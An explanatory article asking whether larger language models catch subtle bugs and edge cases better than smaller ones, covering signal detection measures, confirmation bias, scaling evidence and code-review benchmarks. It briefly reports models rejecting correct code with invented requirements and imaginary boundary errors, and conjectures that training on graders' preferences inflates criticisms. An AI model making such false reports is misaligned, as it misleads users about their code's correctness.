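# Do larger AI models detect subtle errors and edge cases better than smaller ones? Separating capability from the reader's expectations

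## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text and code from very large collections of examples. Developers train them in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Many commercial developers keep that number secret and sell a family of models at several prices. People who use these models to check work, especially to review code, often report that the larger model in a family catches more of the unusual inputs that nobody tested, or is better at judging which ones matter. The same belief is at issue in the dispute over whether small models could have found the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found in real software.

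Suppose a programmer writes a function that splits a restaurant bill by dividing the total by the number of guests and rounding each share to the nearest cent. The function passes its tests, which split 20.00 among four people and 30.00 among three. The programmer gives the function to a small model, which suggests a clearer variable name, and then to a large one, which points out that 10.00 split among three guests gives three shares of 3.33, one cent short of the total. No test covers this case. The remark is correct, and the programmer concludes that the large model has better judgement.

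The vanished cent is a subtle error, a mistake that gets past ordinary reading or the existing tests. The bill that does not divide evenly is an edge case (programmers also say corner case), an unusual input or situation that a design may not handle. "Larger" can mean having more parameters or, where the developer keeps the number secret, belonging to a higher and more expensive tier of a product family, so anyone comparing models has to specify which. The cleanest comparisons use sibling models, which are models of different sizes from the same developer and ideally from the same release.

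The programmer may be right, but at least three other things could explain the same experience. First, the large model may have made fifteen remarks, on matters such as negative totals, zero guests and currencies without cents, and one happened to identify a real error. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model grading code required error handling that the code did not need. Second, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can bring a different answer the next time. If each model mentions the lost cent in half of its runs, then in one comparison in four the large model will mention it and the small one won't, even though they are equally likely to find it. Third, the large model may have raised many false alarms over the past month, and the programmer remembers only the lost cent.

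An informal comparison does not settle any of these. Users commonly choose between models by trying tasks from their own work, often reading the outputs side by side, and adapting both the prompts and the standard of judgement to themselves. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) calls this vibe-testing. It is a reasonable way to find a model that suits one's work, but it cannot distinguish a model that finds more real errors from one that raises more false alarms, because it doesn't require users to count the complaints that were wrong.

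### Detection, anticipation and weighing

"Better judgement" also combines three separate abilities. Detection is finding an error when asked to look for one, which is all the programmer asked for. Anticipation is handling an edge case that nobody mentioned while doing another task. If the programmer had asked for a bill-splitting function instead, a model that anticipates would have assigned the spare cent to somebody without being told to. Weighing is deciding whether an edge case is worth fixing. The cent hardly matters among friends at a restaurant, but in an accounting program, where the shares must add up to the total, it stops the books from balancing.

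Detecting a bug can be very different from anticipating one. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real change to Pytest, a widely used tool for testing Python programs. A contributor altered how Pytest recognises a virtual environment, a self-contained folder of installed software, so that it looked for Python's standard marker file. The change passed its tests and review. Twenty-three days later, it emerged that Pytest was collecting test files from packages installed in environments made with conda, another popular tool, because those environments do not contain the marker file. A second change fixed the fault two days after that. Someone told to "find the bug" in the first change already knows there is probably one and only has to locate it. The contributor had no such hint and was busy with something else.

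Detecting errors on request therefore does not show that a model can anticipate them, because the request itself implies that the code may be flawed. Patel and colleagues built their test around this gap because models in earlier benchmarks had been told to look for bugs. Writing careful code does not show that a model can detect errors either. A model may check every input out of habit, as its training examples did, and still miss a flaw in someone else's design.

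Weighing is even further removed, because much of the information it requires is not in the code. Whether the conda problem deserved an urgent repair depends on how many people use conda, how badly the failure affects them, and what the repair might break. A model could list forty genuine edge cases without being able to tell which two to fix. A test of anticipation does not measure this ability either. The one that Patel and colleagues built runs the tests that came with the later repair. It deducts nothing for needless precautions against inputs that never occur, as long as they break no test, so a model that guards against everything could score well.

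A model that weighs errors well may find the lost cent, judge it trivial, and leave it out of its review. Someone reading the review can't tell this omission from a failure of detection. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty about models that must decide whether to act, where a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish a model that fails to recognise a situation from one that recognises it but is reluctant to act.

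### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for complaining

Detection is the easiest of the three to measure if the tester knows which items contain flaws. An item might be a function, a proof or a paragraph of a translation, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it. Flagging a flawed item is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged.

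Some papers reverse these terms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses "false positive" for buggy code that the reviewer accepted, which is a miss under the definitions above. A reader comparing figures across papers has to check how each one defines its terms.

A test made only of flawed items can measure only the hit rate, so a reviewer that flags everything gets a perfect score. Axelsson (1999), in a footnote to *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the problem with a rule that calls everything with a large red nose a clown. The rule finds all the clowns, but it also flags Rudolph the reindeer. Clean controls, which are sound items mixed in with the flawed ones, expose these false alarms. The most demanding control is a patched twin, the same item with its flaw repaired. A reviewer that flags a function merely because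 it handles passwords will also flag the twin. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes this failure in a system for finding security flaws.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, provides the standard way to measure from both rates how well a reviewer separates flawed items from sound ones, regardless of how readily it flags items. The theory assumes that each item arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed items arouse more on average, but the levels for flawed and sound items overlap considerably. The reviewer flags every item that arouses suspicion above a threshold, so lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) compares this to a jury, where instructions about reasonable doubt can change its willingness to convict without changing its ability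 to tell the guilty from the innocent.

Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion of flawed items and that of sound items, measured in units of their spread:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0; z(0.90) is about 1.28, and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell flawed from sound, and a larger d′ means it distinguishes them better. Researchers now apply the same formula to language models. For instance, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to their refusals of unsafe and safe requests.

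Suppose two models review 100 flawed items and 100 sound ones. Model A flags 90 of the flawed items and 60 of the sound ones, while Model B flags 70 and 10. The lower rows of the table apply the same rates to 1,000 items from ordinary work, 20 of which (2%) are flawed.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| z(hit rate) | 1.28 | 0.52 |
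| z(false-alarm rate) | 0.25 | −1.28 |
| d′ | about 1.0 | about 1.8 |
| Flags raised on 1,000 ordinary items | 606 | 112 |
| Flags that are right | 18 | 14 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 3% | 12.5% |

B is much better than A at telling flawed items from sound ones, even though A finds more flaws and a user who looks only at what each model found will prefer it. If A's threshold were strict enough that it flagged only 10 of the 100 sound items, as B does, the theory predicts that it would catch 40 of the flawed ones, compared with B's 70. If B flagged sound items as often as A does, it would catch about 98 of the flawed ones. Subtracting the share of sound items flagged from the share of flawed items caught is no substitute for d′, because the result changes with the threshold. B scores 0.60 at its own threshold and 0.38 at the looser one, though its ability is the same.

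When only the raw rates are available, a quick check is to compare how hits and false alarms change. According to *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), hits and false alarms that rise together tend to indicate a shift in readiness to respond. More hits with fewer false alarms can only come from better separation.

The last row of the table is precision, the share of a reviewer's flags that are right. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of items that are flawed. In the test, where half the items had flaws, A's precision was 60%. In ordinary work it falls to 3%, because sound items outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1 and A flags most of the sound ones. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the base rate, which is why *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses them to compare tools that check citations.

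When flaws are rare, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the hit rate. Raising A's hit rate to 100% increases its precision to only 3.3%, while keeping the hit rate unchanged and cutting the false-alarm rate to 10% increases it to 15.5%. Axelsson illustrates the effect with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

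A catches four more flaws per thousand items than B, but B would catch more than A if its threshold were lowered until it raised as many false alarms. *Recall Without Discrimination* argues that in security work a missed vulnerability may lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes up an engineer's time. This is a fair reason to set a low threshold, but not to prefer A over B.

d′ cannot be calculated directly when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Testers commonly add half a case to the hits and to the false alarms, and one to each total, to avoid this. A more serious limitation is that d′ is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for flawed and sound items. This can be checked with graded ratings but not, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain, with yes-or-no answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports unequal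 widths in all three language models tested on factual questions. The predicted catches of 40 and 98 are therefore approximations, and a small gap in d′ between two models with very different thresholds deserves little weight.

### Confirmation bias and expectation effects

The programmer's belief may also come partly from the programmer's own confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and remember what fits a belief already held. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stresses that this is mostly unwitting and that people can show it without any stake in the outcome. He quotes Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that believers in omens notice when an omen comes true and overlook the failures, even when the failures are far more common.

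The way people look for evidence can mislead them even if they remember all of it perfectly. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, which Nickerson discusses, the player must find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. A player who suspects "successive even numbers" and tries only sequences such as 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" every time, and will never learn that the rule was any three rising numbers. Someone who gives difficult code only to the large model and is pleased with the results is in the same position, because the small model might have produced satisfactory results too.

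Such a tester leaves out the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. Suppose a large model with superior judgement would mention the lost cent four times in five, and a large model that merely complains a lot would mention it just as often. The ratio is then 1, and the remark gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

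An expectation effect is a change in a person's judgement caused by what they were told or believed beforehand. Nickerson describes a design by the psychologists John Darley and Paget Gross that isolates this effect. Two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test, but one group believed the child came from a well-off background and the other believed the child came from a poor one. Any systematic difference between the groups' ratings would therefore have to come from that belief. Experiments that show people the same output under different model names use the same logic.

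Confirmation bias and expectation effects overlap, and Nickerson treats both under the heading of confirmation bias. They are worth separating because they act at different points. Confirmation bias, in the narrower sense, affects which outputs a person collects and remembers, while an expectation effect changes how they judge a single output. A complete log of every remark, right and wrong, protects against forgotten misses but doesn't stop the model's name from influencing each judgement. Hiding the name addresses the expectation, but the person may still recall only the impressive remarks. Confirmation bias also favours the existing belief by definition, whereas an expectation effect can work against it, as when a reader who expects brilliance from the large model marks down a remark for being ordinary.

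Neither one shows the belief is false. The programmer may expect the large model to be better and read its reviews too generously, and the model may still discriminate better.

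## Why size could matter, and what else differs between a large and a small model

A larger model might really be better at telling flawed work from sound work. It can store more facts, it may make fewer mistakes over a long chain of steps, and its ability to check answers may improve faster with size than its ability to produce them.

### Rare facts and long chains

To spot the Pytest fault, a reviewer has to know that environments made with conda lack Python's standard marker file. They can't work this out from the code under review, so they must have come across it before or look it up. Anyone can find the lost cent, however, by trying to divide 10.00 by three.

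Size should matter more for the conda fault. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that better training can fit more reasoning skill into fewer parameters, but that a fact that can't be derived from other facts always takes up space in the model. Earlier experiments estimated that models can store roughly two to four bits per parameter. Li tested 201 models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Among the 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

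Li's method guarantees part of this result, because he dropped the candidate questions, about 15% of the total, that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran the analysis and objected to much of it, but they found a similar slope in every reasonable subset of models. They also confirmed that recall at a fixed size had not improved with time. The questions cover facts such as the year a university opened, so extending the result to the quirks of conda is an inference, though a natural one. A model that can search documentation does not need to store those quirks, but something still has to prompt the search.

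The number of steps matters too. To foresee the Pytest fault, a reviewer has to see that without the marker file, Pytest won't recognise the environment and will therefore collect unwanted tests. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without an error about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 60%. A small advantage on each step can therefore look like a qualitative difference in ability.

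That calculation assumes that slips are independent and go uncorrected, but models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes recover. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning on school mathematics problems. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, but gave the right final answer without visible correction in 55% to 78%. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model tested, openly recovered in 42.7% of cases and silently in another 20.1%. Someone who read only the reasoning would think the smallest model was far better at noticing mistakes, but its final answers show no such lead.

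### The gap between checking and producing

It takes much longer to solve a sudoku than to check a finished one. Song and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this familiar difference into a quantity that researchers can measure. Suppose a model f gives an answer y to a question x, and let u(x, y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's accuracy is the average of u over the questions and over the answers that the model produces:

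J(f) = E[u(x, y)]

The same model then scores its own answers, and a filter keeps those with high scores or gives them more weight. If f_w stands for the model's answers after filtering, the generation-verification gap is the improvement in accuracy:

gap = J(f_w) − J(f)

The relative gap is the gap divided by the room left for improvement, 1 − J(f). If filtering raises a small model's accuracy from 40% to 52%, the gap is 12 points and the relative gap is 20%. If it raises a large model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, the gap is 10 points but the relative gap is 50%.

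Song and colleagues found that the relative gap, but not the absolute gap, rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They found no gap on factual questions, which makes sense if recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On sudoku, only the largest models had a gap.

The rise in the relative gap is weaker evidence of better detection than it seems. Suppose two models check their own answers equally well, each flagging 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, and a filter discards the flagged answers. A model that starts at 40% accuracy then reaches 67%, a relative gap of 44%. A model that starts at 80% reaches 92%, a relative gap of 62%. The second gap is larger only because that model started with more right answers. However, Song and colleagues also found that stronger models' errors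 are harder to detect, so a large model that catches the same share of its own errors as a small one is detecting harder errors. Pretraining computation depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so the finding does not isolate the effect of size.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked models as they learned made-up facts. The models could check a fact before they could produce it, and the gap between the two abilities then usually closed, faster in larger models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weak checkers, so the checking does not have to come from one large model. With Weaver, smaller models could match the performance of larger ones.

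### Reasons for doubt

After pretraining, developers adjust a model using grades that people or other models give to its outputs. A grader who cannot tell whether criticisms are correct may well prefer the review with more of them. Training on such grades would reward the model for making more criticisms. It would report errors more readily, with more hits and more false alarms, while d′ stayed the same. This is a conjecture, and a small model trained on the same grades would change in the same way. The effect would distort a comparison of sizes if a developer trained its flagship model this way for longer.

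Training can also make a model decline to answer more often. Li's test estimates a model's size from its score and gives no credit for declining. Claude Opus 4.8 scored so much lower than Claude Opus 4.6 that the estimate fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters to 236 billion. Li attributes this to more frequent refusals and does not think the models shrank.

Models may also share errors. If a large model and a smaller one from the same family learned the same misconception from the same text, the large one will miss the small one's mistake. Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% do. Li found that the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer to obscure questions can reveal whether they share weights or a training lineage. Benjamin and Lawrence did not check this result, and they warn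 that differences in answering style may distort comparisons between developers. Still, if related models tend to make the same mistakes, a small model from another developer could be a more useful second reviewer than a larger one from the same family.

The most direct challenge is inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models grow. Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* describes an early example, TruthfulQA, a set of more than 800 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Larger models generally gave fewer correct answers than smaller ones. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $100,000 for further examples. No entry won a first or second prize, but eleven won third prizes, and the organisers identified four causes:

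- The model answers a similar question instead of the one asked.
- The examples in the prompt contain a misleading pattern.
- The model imitates undesirable text from its training data.
- The model follows a familiar pattern even when the prompt tells it not to.

A model's tendency to follow familiar patterns matters most for subtle errors. James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested models including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J on sentences such as "few squirrels gather nuts" and "few squirrels gather nails". The models had trouble predicting a sensible last word after "few", and the larger ones did worse. Michaelov attributes this to larger models learning the link between squirrels and nuts more strongly, so that it overwhelms the word "few", which reverses the meaning. A model reviewing code could miss one altered comparison sign in a standard routine in the same way.

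We can't assume these results hold for the models of 2026. Follow-up research to the prize found U-shaped scaling, where performance fell with size and then recovered in still larger models, though Ameya Prabhu, one of the organisers, cautioned that this happened on only some tasks. The old experiments show that a larger model can be worse at something, but not that any particular decline persists. The idea is still relevant, however, because the security company AISLE has reported near-inverse scaling among recent models on a security task.

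### Which model is the larger one?

Since the leading developers keep parameter counts secret, outsiders often infer them from prices. Claude Mythos costs about five times more, which Todd treats as some evidence that it is about five times larger in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But prices also reflect competition. Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Chinese companies kept competing aggressively on price even as their models grew much larger. According to a headline beside overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the price of Qwen3.5-27B rose by a third for input and two thirds for output in November 2026, while the model still had 27 billion parameters.

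Guesses about training are also unreliable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said people often overestimate the computation behind the company's models.

Li's questions about obscure facts offer another way to estimate a model's size, since its score suggests how many parameters it would need to store those facts. The first version of his paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they do not trust either. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

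Such estimates can even rank models in the wrong order. Among models whose parameter counts are public, Li estimated about 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

A higher tier may not be a larger model. OpenAI's Pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored only about one point above the standard versions on Li's questions. GPT-5.4 Pro gained 5.5 points, but Li considers that too little to interpret given the method's error. He suggests that the Pro tiers offer more reasoning and stronger later training rather than more stored facts. A user who attributes a better review to a larger model may therefore be seeing the effect of longer reasoning in a similar network.

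Even a published parameter count can be ambiguous. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for one token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters in total but uses 17 billion per token, fewer than Qwen3.5-27B, a dense model that uses all 27 billion for every token.

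For stored knowledge, the total parameter count seems to matter more than the active count. Among the mixture-of-experts models in Li's data, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think the narrow range of active counts exaggerates this difference, but they agree that a mixture model with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts like a dense model of that size. The 397-billion model should therefore have the advantage on the conda fault. The lost cent takes calculation and no obscure knowledge, and the 27-billion model applies more parameters to each token, so there is much less reason to expect the larger model to win there.

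### What changes along with size

Even when the counts are known, two models on sale rarely differ in size alone.

A larger model may have learned from more text than a smaller one, or from different text, and developers sometimes train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Only comparing models trained on the same amount of the same text removes this difference. Some model families built for research allow this comparison, but models that share a brand name were not necessarily trained on the same text.

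Training after pretraining can change a model greatly without adding parameters. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. The two claims are compatible, because later training may bring out more of the same potential in one model than in another.

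Practice at checking seems to help bring out a model's ability to detect errors. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that training a model to verify programming solutions before training it to write them raised its eventual accuracy from about 0.33 to 0.38, with reasoning of similar length. To isolate the effect of size, a tester would have to give the large and small models the same later training, or compare them before either has had any.

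Reasoning effort is easier to control. Li compared 30 models with extended reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised the score in 18 cases, by as much as 17.3 points, but lowered one score by 11 points. A setting labelled "high" may allow different amounts of reasoning in each model, so both models should get the same allowance of reasoning tokens, preferably at several levels.

The harness is the software around a model that gives it files, tools and repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that allows five attempts and no external tools, although other measures sped up around when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. A model's lead may therefore depend on the tools its training prepared it to use. Running both models in the same harness removes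 the obvious inequality, and repeating the test in a second harness shows whether the first one favored either model.

Release date matters because training methods improve quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given level of capability takes about six times less training computation each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure at 16 to 60 times, but a commenter on its LessWrong copy replied that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive that result. Even a few months may now matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

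Comparing large and small models from the same family, released together, avoids this problem. Comparing an old large model with a new small one can still be informative, because Li's results imply that the new model may have caught up in reasoning but not in its stock of obscure facts. If the new model was also better at detecting faults like the conda one, without looking anything up, that would seriously weaken the argument that large models have an advantage because they store more facts.

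Price affects what counts as a fair test, although it doesn't change the model itself. If the large model costs five times as much per review, the same money buys five reviews from the small one. Suppose a single review by the small model catches a given error 30% of the time and wrongly flags a sound item 5% of the time. If the runs are independent, five reviews have an 83% chance of catching the error at least once and a 23% chance of flagging the sound item at least once. Comparing single reviews shows which model is more capable, but deciding which is the better buy requires comparing them at equal spending.

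## Tests with known errors in code

To measure how well a model detects bugs, a tester needs code whose bugs they already know. They give the model one piece of code at a time, ask whether it is correct or what is wrong with it, and compare the answers with a key. The conclusions they can draw depend mainly on where the bugs came from and whether the test also includes correct code.

Many tests include no correct code, so they can't measure false alarms. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (Ilić Vulićević, 2026) tested two small models on 349 functions with real bugs from 17 Python projects. The prompt stated that each function contained a bug, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one new word from the actual fix. Llama 3.2 scored 43.3% and Mistral 44.4%, a difference well within chance. This scoring favours long answers, which have more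 chances to include the right word, so a larger model could score higher just by writing more.

### Injected bugs and real ones

The easiest way to get known bugs is to inject them. A tester takes working code and changes one thing, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to". The tester can make as many bugs as needed, knows where each one is, and can use the original code as a clean control. Another way is to find bug fixes in a project's history and show the reviewer the code from before each fix. These bugs are mistakes that people really made and overlooked. But a fix often includes unrelated changes, and the old code may contain other bugs that nobody has found.

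Injected bugs seem easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models on designs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with a real bug and a version with an injected bug. Together, the models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the injected bug in only 9 of 504. They rejected the correct version about equally often in both tests (22% and 21%).

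The "real" bugs here are mistakes that language models made when writing the designs, so they may differ from human mistakes. Mahmud's suggested explanation is that an injected bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a language model's mistake is in code that the model generated to look right. If so, many injected bugs are not subtle, and a test built from them is a poor measure of how well models detect the errors that users care about most.

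### A smaller model that scored higher

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) gave five models the same prompt and 150 code changes to review. One hundred contained injected bugs. The other fifty were pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review before accepting), each of which had fixed a real bug in a well-known project such as React or Flask. A program matched the models' comments to the answer key by file, line and type of problem, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the unclear cases.

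The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | F1, injected bugs | F1, real pull requests | F1, all 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 | 0.343 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 | 0.326 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 | 0.322 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 | 0.310 |

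Haiku is a lower-tier model than Sonnet and cost less than a third as much per review, but it scored higher on both kinds of bug. Kumar and colleagues conclude that once a model is capable enough, a larger one may not improve code review, and they recommend Haiku.

The overall gap of 0.022 is too small to support that. Haiku found 92 of the roughly 340 problems in the key and Sonnet found 80. If each problem were an independent trial, two equally good models would differ by 12 or more about a quarter of the time. The scoring also varied by more than the gap. GPT-5.4 mini's score on the 100 injected bugs is 0.806 in one part of the paper and 0.753 in another. Pooling Haiku's comments with a second model's lowers recall from 0.293 to 0.226 or less, which can't happen if the scoring is consistent, because the pool still contains everything Haiku found. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their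 sample is too small to establish small differences, but point out that Haiku beat Sonnet in three tests. Those tests weren't all independent, because the largest reused the 100 injected bugs from another.

The better evidence comes from a separate benchmark by the company Martian, with 50 other pull requests and 136 problems that people had selected. Haiku found 56 of these problems and Sonnet only 30, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Haiku also made 116 comments that matched none of the problems, compared with Sonnet's 55. Haiku made twice as many comments overall, and 33% of them were right, compared with 35% of Sonnet's. Haiku could get this result by having a lower threshold for reporting problems, even if it were no better than Sonnet at telling real errors from correct code. Neither benchmark includes error-free code as a control, so we can't tell whether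 Sonnet would have matched Haiku if the prompt had asked it to report every suspicion.

The ranking also depends on the weight given to minor problems. When Kumar and colleagues counted a critical finding eight times as much as a minor one, Sonnet led by 0.543 to 0.485.

The two models also come from different releases. Sonnet 4.6 is newer, so progress in training should have helped it, which makes Haiku's result more surprising. But Anthropic may also have trained one to comment more readily than the other, and this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of size.

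The most striking result is the fall from 0.847 on injected bugs to 0.066 on real ones. Kumar and colleagues conclude that tests with injected bugs greatly exaggerate what models can do. That may be true, but the real pull requests were also much longer, with a median of 117 lines against 5. No injected change had more than 40 lines, while 48 of the 50 real ones had more than 50, so it is almost impossible to separate the effect of length from that of using real bugs.

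The key for the real pull requests is doubtful too. Kumar and colleagues generated it automatically from the lines that each fix removed or changed, and they acknowledge that some of those lines may have been unrelated to the bug. They also don't mention reversing the fixes before showing the pull requests to the models. If the models saw the pull requests as submitted, the bugs were already fixed, and the models got credit for criticizing code that the fixes removed or changed. In Mahmud's test, where the design stayed the same, real bugs raised the miss rate only from 1.8% to 5.6%, so the origin of the bugs alone probably doesn't explain a twelvefold drop.

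### Correct comments that the key leaves out

F1 counts every comment that isn't in the key as a mistake. A model that finds a real bug missing from the key loses as much precision as a model that invents one. This could be especially unfair to a model that notices unusual edge cases, since those are the bugs a key is most likely to lack. For this reason, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) does not report precision for its reviewers.

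An incomplete answer key can make precision look much lower than it is. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to find bugs in 20 software projects as they stood in January 2025. The key listed 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. No model had a precision above 8.1%. But when a panel of four of the same models checked a sample of the findings by trying to demonstrate each bug, it confirmed 84% of those missing from the key. The researchers graded some of the same findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with 93% of them where both reached a conclusion. They estimate that even a perfect list of the bugs that maintainers would fix within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26% to 47% against this key.

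The models and the maintainers also tended to find different kinds of errors. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the models' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle an input variant it was supposed to support made up 18.0% of the fixes but only 7.7% of the findings. Relative to the maintainers, the models were therefore weakest on a very common kind of edge case.

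*CodeReviewBench* (2026) found that rankings by precision carried over from one code-review benchmark to another, but rankings by recall or F1 did not reliably do so. Sonnet had higher precision than Haiku in both of Kumar and colleagues' comparisons, so that lead may be more likely to hold on other code than Haiku's lead in F1.

### Rejecting correct code

Clean controls avoid the problem of unlisted comments, because the reviewer only has to say whether a program is correct. Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen used this design in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, published in March 2026. For each short programming task from the collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, they paired a correct program with a buggy one. Five models judged every program under three prompts, which required a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, and a verdict with an explanation and a fix.

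The models were much stricter when asked for more than a verdict. GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, but 120 when it also had to explain and fix the code. It accepted four buggy programs in the first case and none in the second. Averaged over all models and collections, false alarms (the paper's "false negatives") rose from 41.9% to 60.7% and misses fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. Jin and Chen call the excessive rejection of correct code "overcorrection".

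They also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Almost half were vague claims that the logic was wrong, 14.1% were based on invented requirements, and 13.2% reported errors at boundaries that the code handled correctly. An imaginary boundary error reads just like the remark about the lost cent, so a programmer who doesn't try the input will give the model credit for both.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Sabry Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models, mostly from cheaper tiers. Farrag first checked the answer key and found serious errors. The tests for MBPP, the largest collection, defined their checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded passed, including 252 of the buggy ones. MBPP's 533 pairs also came from only 91 tasks, so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times.

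Farrag removed the programs whose labels failed the check and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, which left 424 correct programs and 612 buggy ones. On this set, false alarms rose from 10.6% when the models gave only a verdict to 16.0% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. Misses barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%. Even when Farrag scored them with the original, faulty labels, the new models rejected far less code than the old ones, so the better labels explain only part of the improvement.

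Farrag looked more closely at the programs that reviewers had rejected and found that 79 of the 424 programs labeled "correct" in the corrected key fail on some valid inputs. Many were Java programs that mishandled very large numbers or the remainders of negative ones. For 29 of them, the only fault was an edge case at a numeric limit. In one batch of 39 newly confirmed defects, 29 had already been named by at least one reviewer.

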